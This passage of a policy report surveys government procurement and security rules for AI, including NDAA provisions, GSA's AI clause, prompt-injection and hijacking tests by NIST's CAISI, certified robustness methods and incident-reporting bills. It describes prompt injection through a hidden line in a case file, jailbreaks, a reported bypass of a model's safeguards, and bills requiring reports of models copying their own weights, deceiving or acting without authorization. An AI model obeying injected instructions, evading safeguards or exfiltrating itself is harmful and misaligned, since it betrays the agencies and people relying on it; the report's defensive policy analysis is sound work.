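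Congress also told the secretary to weigh the harm of slowing AI development and deployment against the risks that the rules would reduce, and to design the requirements so that the department can openly compare competing ones. As far as practicable, each rule must suit the specific task, so a firm that only hosts a model should face different requirements from the firm that trained it. The law sets no threshold for meeting these duties. The secretary must impose some requirements on contractors, but could cite the text to justify light ones.

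Those requirements apply to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department. If a software firm sells the department an assistant built on another company's model, the requirements cover the firm, but they may not cover the model's developer unless the new rules extend them to the firm's suppliers.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It requires only a progress update to Congress within 180 days, a date Crowell & Moring calculates as June 16, 2026. CMMC took about six years to go from a provision in a defense law to a finished program.

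U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the department's own conduct. It gave the secretary 180 days to put in place a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats specific to AI, and the list is much closer to what worries people about language models. The threats include prompt injection, jailbreaks, model tampering, model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers), and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in a model file so that it runs when a user loads the model). The policy must also set standards for testing and auditing. A second document, due to the armed services committees on August 31, 2026, was to describe where the department's AI security falls short, including the risks from AI software that staff use without permission.

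The progress update and the review both go to committees of Congress, and neither section requires the department to publish them, so suppliers can't count on seeing the Pentagon's conclusions. In October 2026 the department gave its buyers contract language on a different matter, the administration's rules on truthful and ideologically neutral AI. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break those rules. Depending on the risk, officials may also ask about evaluations and safeguards. The answers could include useful information about security, but following this contract language doesn't show that a supplier's weights are safe.

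Other parts of the same law may add to the framework. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1533 gives a separate team until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing models, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

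### The General Services Administration's clause in three versions

GSA moved faster than the Pentagon. In 2026 it wrote three versions of its clause for AI contracts, which differ in how much a buyer can ask of companies it has no contract with.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) described how the June draft differed, and Mondaq (2026) compared that draft with September's final clause.

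| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of government data | "Reasonable" safeguards; people may see the data only where strictly necessary, and the supplier logs it | Specific technical controls that stop the supplier's staff from reading the data | Safeguards against unauthorized access, disclosure and use |
| Planned changes | 30 days' notice before changing the AI systems or service providers | 30 days' notice, now also for changes to data protection or FedRAMP status | 30 days' notice; 5 business days after a model's provider announces its retirement |
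| Incidents | 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected incident | 72 hours, for any incident at any company handling government data | 72 hours, if the incident affects the model used in the contract and may affect government data |
| Other companies | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI | Four roles, each with its own set of duties | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

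Some duties hardly changed across the three versions. All three limit where suppliers may keep government data and require suppliers to separate it from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days if they identify a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards. After an incident, they must send daily updates and preserve the evidence for 90 days.

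The rules for other companies in the supply chain changed most between the March and June drafts. Under the March draft, the supplier of the document assistant would have been responsible for its model developer's compliance with every point in the clause, even if the developer did not know about the contract. The June draft divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and required the contractor either to pass on the duties for each role or to collect attestations. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would still be responsible for companies with no legal tie to the government.

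The problem was especially clear with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A contractor can use such a model without dealing with the developer, so there may be nobody to accept the obligations. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called these obligations unworkable (PSC 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, quoted in FedScoop, proposed a simpler principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

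The September clause largely adopts that principle. If the supplier runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never handles the case files and has no duties to the agency. If the supplier sends each file to the developer's servers, the duties extend to the developer. This is a sensible way to protect case files, but it protects less well against a poisoned model, because the person who could have poisoned it works for the developer, which may have no duties under the contract. The supplier must still use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but that doesn't include a developer with no connection to the supplier who simply published a model online.

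The requirement to report incidents also became narrower. Under the June wording, a break-in at a subcontractor might have required a notice even if no government data was at risk. The September clause drops such cases and, as Mondaq explains, lets a supplier reuse a report already made under FedRAMP or another federal program, as long as it has substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time. The rule on retirement notices makes a similar compromise: if a supplier learns of a retirement from the model's developer too late to give 30 days' warning, it has five business days from when the developer tells it.

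GSA's clause relies more on duties than on certificates, partly because GSA has limited freedom to ask for them. Its own rules, set out in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), must not require a certification from a bidder or contractor unless a federal statute on such requirements allows it. That statute generally demands either a specific law or a written justification approved at the top of the agency. The March draft told suppliers to "certify deletion" of government data, but according to Legal 500, the September version requires them to document it.

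Reactions were fairly positive. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology said in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* that the clause was a stronger foundation for protecting government data in AI systems. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, the trade group that had welcomed the end of section 6722, still saw parts that could keep technology companies away. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from October 19, 2026. Contracting officers can add it to older contracts, and MeriTalk reports that GSA will change its large standing contracts, the Federal Supply Schedules, by mass modification.

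### FedRAMP and the standards that bind nobody yet

The security check an online document assistant is most likely to face is FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services. Under the traditional process, a service at the middle level must satisfy 323 controls from NIST's main catalog. An accredited assessor tests the service, an agency authorizes it, and other agencies can reuse the result. Since 2025 the program has been building a faster route, called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. In August 2025 the program began giving priority to AI chat services for federal staff.

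Before that, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their technology through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for accreditation of their own, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* (August 2025). This was a reasonable arrangement, and it meant that the same model could reach agencies through an authorized service or lack authorization, depending on whose servers it ran on. The authorization shows that the servers and the people running them meet the controls, but not how the model responds to a hostile file.

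Two OMB memoranda, M-25-22 on buying AI and M-26-05 on software and hardware, bind agencies and affect a supplier only through the terms an agency writes into its contract. M-26-05 lets each agency head decide what assurance to require, so a small civilian agency could comply with both memoranda whether it asked the supplier for a full outside assessment or for very little.

NIST is also adapting its control catalog to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays, which are selections of existing controls with notes on how to apply them to a particular technology. The proposal covered five situations, including using a generative AI assistant, using a single AI agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. For the document assistant, an overlay could explain what it means to limit the access rights of a program that reads untrusted files and acts on them. Agencies already have to use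 the catalog, so overlays are probably the easiest way to get AI-specific controls into ordinary purchases. But an overlay is guidance and binds a supplier only if the agency puts it in the contract.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under both, developers should consider attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection and test their systems before release, so the two cover more than CMMC does. Neither applies to a purchase unless the buyer requires it. For many contracts, British central government requires Cyber Essentials, a certificate that covers five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and timely software updates, and nothing specific to AI.

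The European Union's AI Act binds suppliers whatever the contract says. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. An assistant that helps decide who gets public benefits would probably count as high-risk, while one that only summarizes old letters probably would not. For most high-risk uses, the supplier assesses its own system and attests that it conforms, subject to fines. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses like benefits decisions. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, which is close to the aim of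 section 1513.

### Exclusion by origin or designation

Some rules exclude a supplier however good its controls are. Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, and AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea more generally. The secretary can waive the ban case by case, for research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service. GSA's March draft prohibited any foreign AI component, but the clause now in force directs contractors to "maximize" their use of American systems and to disclose changes made for foreign governments. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work, The Record reported. American companies can be excluded too. The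 Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reported in October that the company was seeking a rehearing of its challenge by the full appeals court in Washington. A June 2026 presidential memorandum also directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). A supplier's origin is quick to check and matters for some threats, since a hostile government could order a company to plant a backdoor. But it is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks by outsiders, because hidden instructions work on American models too.

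### What the controls do about a hostile case file

One objection to this view is that the controls protect weights and data from theft but don't stop someone from attacking the document assistant by sending it a file.

A supplier can meet all 110 requirements, and every control can work, yet the assistant can still obey the hidden line in the case file and leave the complaint out of its summary. The password rules don't help because the attacker never logs in, and the clerk who opens the file is authorized to do so. The malware scanner finds no malicious code because the attack is an ordinary English sentence. Encryption protects the whole file on its way to the model, including the hidden line. Afterwards, the log shows that an authorized user asked for a summary and received one.

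Now suppose the hidden line is an instruction to email the whole file to an outside address. The controls can help a great deal here. The NIST standard requires contractors to give users and programs only the access they need, and to block network traffic unless someone has allowed it. If the supplier applies both rules to the assistant itself, the file won't be sent even if the model follows the instruction. The rules limit what a fooled model can do, though they don't make it harder to fool. For an assistant that can send messages or change records, this may be worth more than a modest improvement in the model.

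Supporters can also point out that the newer texts address hostile inputs. Section 1512 names prompt injection and jailbreaks, and Article 15 covers inputs designed to cause errors. This is an advance on GSA's March draft, which mentions neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks, although the government's right to run its own automated tests for "safety", kept in the September clause, could cover them. But none of these texts sets a maximum success rate for attacks. An assessor can confirm that the supplier has a procedure for testing against hidden instructions and followed it, but the supplier could pass that assessment whether attacks succeed 1% or 40% of the time.

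The objection is right that a CMMC certificate isn't evidence that the assistant will resist a hostile file. But that isn't a reason for agencies to stop asking for these controls, because testing the finished model is a poor way to find a well-hidden backdoor and can't reveal a theft at all.

The harder problem for this view is that the agency, not the supplier, often sets the most useful limits on a fooled model. The agency decides whether the assistant can read one case file at a time or the whole archive, and whether it can send a reply without a clerk's approval. An administrator at the agency can also connect the assistant to the office email after the supplier has passed every assessment.

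## The view that buyers should test the model itself

An agency can directly measure how often hidden instructions work on the document assistant by attacking it and counting the successful attempts. Component lists and assessments of the supplier's controls don't provide this information. Supporters of testing want agencies to set a limit on the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed in a given test, and to buy only products that stay under it.

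### Why measure resistance

The best evidence for this view is how much models differ in resisting attacks. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing unit, tried to hijack agents, models that can act through software tools. NIST reported that agents based on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. A buyer who compared only password rules and lists of patched components would not have seen that difference.

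A model's general ability is also an unreliable guide to its security. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones weren't consistently harder to hijack. An agency that picks the model with the best scores on ordinary tasks may end up with one that is relatively easy to hijack.

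Testing can also cover how the agency has set up the assistant. If an administrator has connected it to the office email, testers can attack it with that connection in place. A measured result is also definite enough to put in a contract. A supplier that reports 12 successful attacks in 2,000 attempts when its records show 300 has plainly misstated a fact.

### What a test requirement has to specify

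A promise that a model "resists attack" is as vague as one that it "is secure" unless the contract describes the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful guide to what a buyer must decide. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Test results depend heavily on the attacker's skill. CAISI put each model to work in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It started with 31 attacks published online, used practice scenarios to choose the most effective one for each model and task, and then counted successes on new scenarios. These attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, so it would have earned a perfect score under a contract that required testing only against published attacks. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds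 of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. NIST reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An upgraded version resisted the old attacks much better, but attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed new ones for that version.

The contract also has to specify what access the attacker gets. A stranger who mails a file to the agency may never see what the assistant does with it, while an employee can try a jailbreak, read the answer and adjust. If the supplier uses an open-weight model, anyone can download a copy and practice attacks in private. They can also remove the model's refusals, so CAISI treats its own jailbreak results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

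The choice of which harms to test for can decide the result. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in 10 tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a browser component step by step. For the document assistant, the agency would want to count an omitted complaint as a harm, but a test designed around stolen files would miss it.

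CAISI published comparisons without a pass mark, so the buyer has to choose one. An agency can tolerate more failures from an assistant whose drafts a clerk reads than from one that sends emails by itself. It can't sensibly require a model to withstand an unlimited number of attacks, because contestants in the public competition hijacked all 13 models at least once.

Finally, the requirement must specify exactly what the testers attack. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users, but it warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security. CAISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards on, including filters where the developer had set them up. It tested GLM-5.2 without any safeguards, as a buyer running the weights itself would receive it. Some of the gap between the models' results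 may therefore come from the filters. A contract for the document assistant should specify the model version, filters, standing instructions and connected tools, and which changes require a new test.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

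| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If an attack works once in a thousand tries, someone who can send the agency 1,000 files has about a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the agency would need a product on which the attack works no more than about once in 19,500 tries. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 58,000 attempts without a single success. The public competition averaged only about 19,000 attempts per model.

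Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. Some attacks work on a given task nearly every time and others almost never do, so repeating them helps less than the formula predicts. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* covers an early experiment by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, in which repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, two tries would have raised it to 82% and three to 92%.

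On the other hand, attackers can reuse an attack that worked, and they learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. CAISI found families of attacks that often worked across models and scenarios, and attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to beat the weaker ones. An attacker might therefore make the first 900 attempts on somebody else's product, where the agency can't see them. But the agency's staff can block a sender after a few suspicious files. The formula is better for comparing different numbers of attempts than for forecasting break-ins.

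An agency might require the following test of the document assistant. Two experienced testers get two weeks and 3,000 attempts against the version the agency will use. They can submit files and read the replies, but they can't see the code. An attempt succeeds if the assistant omits a material fact from a summary or sends anything to an outside address, and the product fails if more than three attempts succeed. A product that passes with three successful attempts has a measured rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the agency would still want a clerk to check the drafts.

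### A mathematical certificate and its limits

A test covers only some of the possible attacks. For some models, a supplier can instead prove that no attack of a certain size will work. The best-known method for large models is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analyzed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The model in the license-plate camera from the 2017 bill, for example, might have to decide which character an image shows. The method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the model on them all. The system then gives the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't change it, because the noisy copies of the altered image look much like the noisy copies of the original.

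Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how small the change must be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model reads "B" in 90% of the noisy copies and "8" in the other 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. In practice p_A and p_B are estimated, and the paper used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which gave certificates that hold with 99.9% confidence.

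The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. An attacker limited to 0.64 could change a single value by that much, or change every value in a typical small color photograph by less than 0.002, which nobody would notice. A sticker that turns 100 black pixels white is a change of about 17, far outside the guarantee. Each certificate covers one image and doesn't guarantee that "B" is correct. On a standard set of photographs, the paper's classifier gave correct answers with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images. A buyer of cameras could write such a figure into a contract, but it would be little help in judging resistance to stickers.

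The guarantee doesn't apply to prompts. Words can't change by a tiny amount the way pixel values can, and replacing "include" with "omit" can reverse an instruction. A person who hides a sentence in a case file also has no reason to keep the change small. The document assistant writes free text, so there is no short list of possible answers to vote on.

Researchers have adapted the idea to language models, with narrower guarantees. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) delete words from the end of a prompt one at a time and run a safety filter on each shortened version. If someone disguises a harmful request by adding up to 20 words of gibberish, one of the shortened versions is the original request, which the filter can recognize. This works for some jailbreaks, but it doesn't help with the case file, where the added sentence is the harmful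 part. *SmoothLLM* (Robey and colleagues, 2023) changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee assumes the attack stops working after a few typos, which is plausible for gibberish but not for an ordinary English sentence.

### Who tests for government buyers

Agencies that want evidence about a language model therefore depend on people who attack it, and few agencies employ such people. CAISI does much of the public testing. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of through the vendor's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of malicious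 prompts in the jailbreak tests, compared with 8% for the US models.

These results support caution about those models, but they are weaker support for a rule about every Chinese model, because GLM-5.2 did better the next year than other Chinese open-weight models on both hijacking and jailbreaks. A ban based on origin, like the one in section 1532, would treat all these models alike.

Under a March 2026 agreement, CAISI also works with GSA to develop ways to evaluate models on USAi, GSA's shared platform for federal AI use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the work will include guidelines for assessing a model before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterward. GSA presents USAi as a place where staff can explore models before deciding what to buy. A small agency could benefit more from this than from a testing mandate it has no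 staff to carry out.

Developers also let CAISI test models before release. The James Madison Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI have done so voluntarily since 2024 and that many other leading developers joined in May 2026. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An agency buying the document assistant might never see the test results for the model inside it.

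The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does similar work. It helped analyze the public hijacking competition, and in July 2026 it worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That joint test did not measure resistance.

### What a model can attack and how well it resists

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how good Kimi K3 is at hacking. In one benchmark, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs, and was scored on how far it got toward a working attack on each. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

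The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no active defenders, so the results apply most directly to small, poorly protected organizations.

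An agency can't infer from any of this whether an assistant built on Kimi K3 would obey a hidden line in a case file. CAISI even uses different set-ups to measure hacking ability and resistance. It switches off the US models' outer safeguards for the first, to see the most the models can do, and leaves them on for the second. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a gap in overall capability, which a buyer also shouldn't read as a gap in security.

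A jailbreak or hijacking does more damage if the model is good at hacking. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 model after reports that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* records Anthropic's reply that other available models could do the same things. That reply was about the model's capabilities and did not address what the Amazon researchers had shown, which was that its safeguards could be bypassed.

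### What federal rules require

In 2024, federal policy came fairly close to requiring evidence of attack tests. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) told agencies what to require in contracts for general-purpose generative AI that several parts of an agency would use. Suppliers had to document their tests before and after deployment, the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses), including by outsiders, and what they had done about the problems. The documents had to be detailed enough for an agency to understand the basis for the conclusions and, if practicable, reproduce the results. OMB encouraged agencies to have the documents cover nine categories of risk, including information security.

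The memorandum set no pass mark, so a supplier could meet this requirement by documenting a very poor result. That result would still have helped a buyer compare offers. A document assistant for one narrow task would have fallen outside the requirement. Woolslayer welcomed the requirement in *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*, writing on behalf of HackerOne, a security company that offers red-teaming and had recommended such a rule.

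The rule applied to solicitations from late March 2025, but OMB replaced the memorandum in April, so the rule had little time to work. The new memorandum, described in the first section, lets each agency decide whether to ask for attack tests or red-teaming documents.

The Pentagon has a firmer duty to assess what it uses. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) created a team under the department's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing models by June 1, 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and rules on how long validation should take. It must also let the department rely on other agencies' assessments, so a CAISI test could count. The depth of an assessment should depend on the risk of the use.

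By January 1, 2028, the department must assess every "major" AI system with this framework. A major system has at least 500 users a year, is in operational use, and is part of an important information system or materially affects one. An assistant that reads sensitive case files for a whole military department would probably qualify, while the same product in a 40-person office would not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped keep the section in the final law, praises it for making assessment systematic. But Congress did not require testers to attack the models, and it did not specify how many attempts they should make or what happens to a system that performs badly. The team might therefore satisfy the law with either a demanding attack test or a questionnaire.

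### Executive Order 14409 and the licensing argument

The government's most ambitious tests of AI models are classified and measure hacking ability. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

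This is of little use to a contracting officer, who can't put a classified score in a public solicitation. A model that qualifies as highly capable of hacking could also be either easy or hard to hijack. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the finished framework and that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A supplier could therefore build its product on a downloadable model that never went through the review.

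There is also a dispute about whether the review is really voluntary. Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, and made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it, because other developers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

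This describes those two releases well, since both companies waited for the government's agreement. It is harder to know whether every developer of a powerful model now needs permission, partly because the rules are secret. Some critics want stricter requirements. A contributor to Just Security considers the benchmark a sound basis but faults the administration for not making the review mandatory. Even a formal license would show only that the government had allowed a model's release, and an agency would still have to find out how the document assistant handles a hostile file.

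De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, as export rules have long done for encryption. The same approach would suit purchasing. An agency could publish the pass mark, the harms that count and the number of attempts so that every bidder knows the target, and keep the attacks secret so that no supplier can train its model on them.

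## The view that duties to report should run for the whole contract

Suppose the document assistant passes a two-week attack test in March. In April the supplier switches to a newer model. In May a researcher publishes a better way to hide instructions in a file, and in June an administrator connects the assistant to the office email. The test report is still accurate for March, but the agency now has a different product, uses it differently and faces better attacks. Some people conclude that an agency should care more about what the supplier must report after signing, and what the agency may do in response, than about the proof it collects beforehand.

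### Why ask again after the sale

The supplier usually learns of security problems first. An agency sees only the attacks on its own assistant, and probably not all of those, while the company running the model may see attacks on thousands of customers. That company is also the only one likely to notice that an employee has copied the weights. An agency with no right to this information may learn of such incidents only from the news.

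A duty to report also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for flaws than a known-defect certificate does. A supplier that reports a flaw during the contract, as S. 1691 would also have required, may face awkward questions but normally keeps the customer. It still has some reason not to report flaws, since contracts come up for renewal.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made this case in an October 2026 letter to the Pentagon and OMB. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that an insider at an AI company could steal weights or plant a backdoor in a military system, and he cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. Banks thought companies could not handle this threat alone and asked for "an ongoing conversation" between them and the Pentagon. He did not identify any new espionage at the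 Pentagon's AI suppliers.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A week earlier, on September 29, Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 (S. 5601). It would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, a company must meet two conditions to count as large. It must have, or be seeking, Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. A firm that sells the Army $2 million worth of document assistants would not have to report, even if it built them on a leading developer's model. The developer might have to report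 under its own contracts, but its reports would go to the Pentagon, and a civilian agency using the same model would have no right to see them.

Contractors would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and protect their models' weights. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would report who has access to the weights, any suspected material security incidents, and past cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting without being prompted. They would submit this information when they bid, and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

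This approach keeps the certificate but makes the supplier sign it at least four times a year. That could be a strong incentive to report, because a company that hid a theft of model weights in February would have to make a false statement by May, and could then be liable under the False Claims Act.

Contractors would have to report urgent developments without waiting for the next certificate. Vincent describes a 72-hour deadline for national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, and a seven-day deadline for material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior. According to The Vanguard USA, the shorter deadline applies to any development that poses an acute national security risk, so it might also cover a sufficiently dangerous vulnerability.

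The notification system reportedly grew out of a bill that Gillibrand had introduced in June in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656). That text sorts incidents in more detail. Contractors would have 72 hours to report:

- theft of weights, including attempts by a model to copy out its own
- attempts by foreign adversaries to get in, for example through compromised staff
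- a compromised supply chain
- poisoned training data or tampering with safety filters

Companies would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not already disclosed, such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action. This bill has no $100 million threshold. It covers any company that provides the department with a model the secretary has designated as a frontier model, so it could apply to the small Army supplier.

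S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has not become law. The annual defense bill may be a more likely route, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* mentions a similar duty that Banks worked on there. Representative Jackson of Texas offered the House Rules Committee a much weaker option, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), under which the Pentagon would publish voluntary guidance for contractors on insider threats.

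### The House reporting program

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes a wider program that covers accidents as well as espionage. The Pentagon would collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities from across the department. Incidents would include near misses and events in which an AI system caused unintended harm, went outside its approved limits or did its job materially worse.

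One official would receive the reports, put them in a standard form, look for patterns and send out alerts. The official would also decide whether each problem needed a response locally, from the program that runs the system, or from the whole department. Problems that needed a department-wide response would require a written corrective plan, and the department would have to check that any mitigations in the plan were in place before it continued using the system.

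The same draft sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for testing beforehand, which makes reports from the field more important.

*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that the draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline and leaves unclear who has to report. Contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected channel, and the department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley considers this less protection than contractors may hope for. The department could presumably still punish a supplier for the flaw itself. Wiley also expects some companies to be more hesitant to show the government unfinished models.

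The reporting program was in the bill that the House passed on July 22 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Its fate now depends on disputes that have little to do with AI. A week before the House vote, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House tied its bill to a contested voter ID measure (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-November, when the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. In early December, twelve senators were asking congressional leaders to remove unrelated provisions on Israel (Yeni Safak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).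 The negotiations have not yet settled whether the reporting program will stay in the bill.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would apply to developers of the most capable models whether or not they sell to the government. They would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and similar incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, whoever their customers are.

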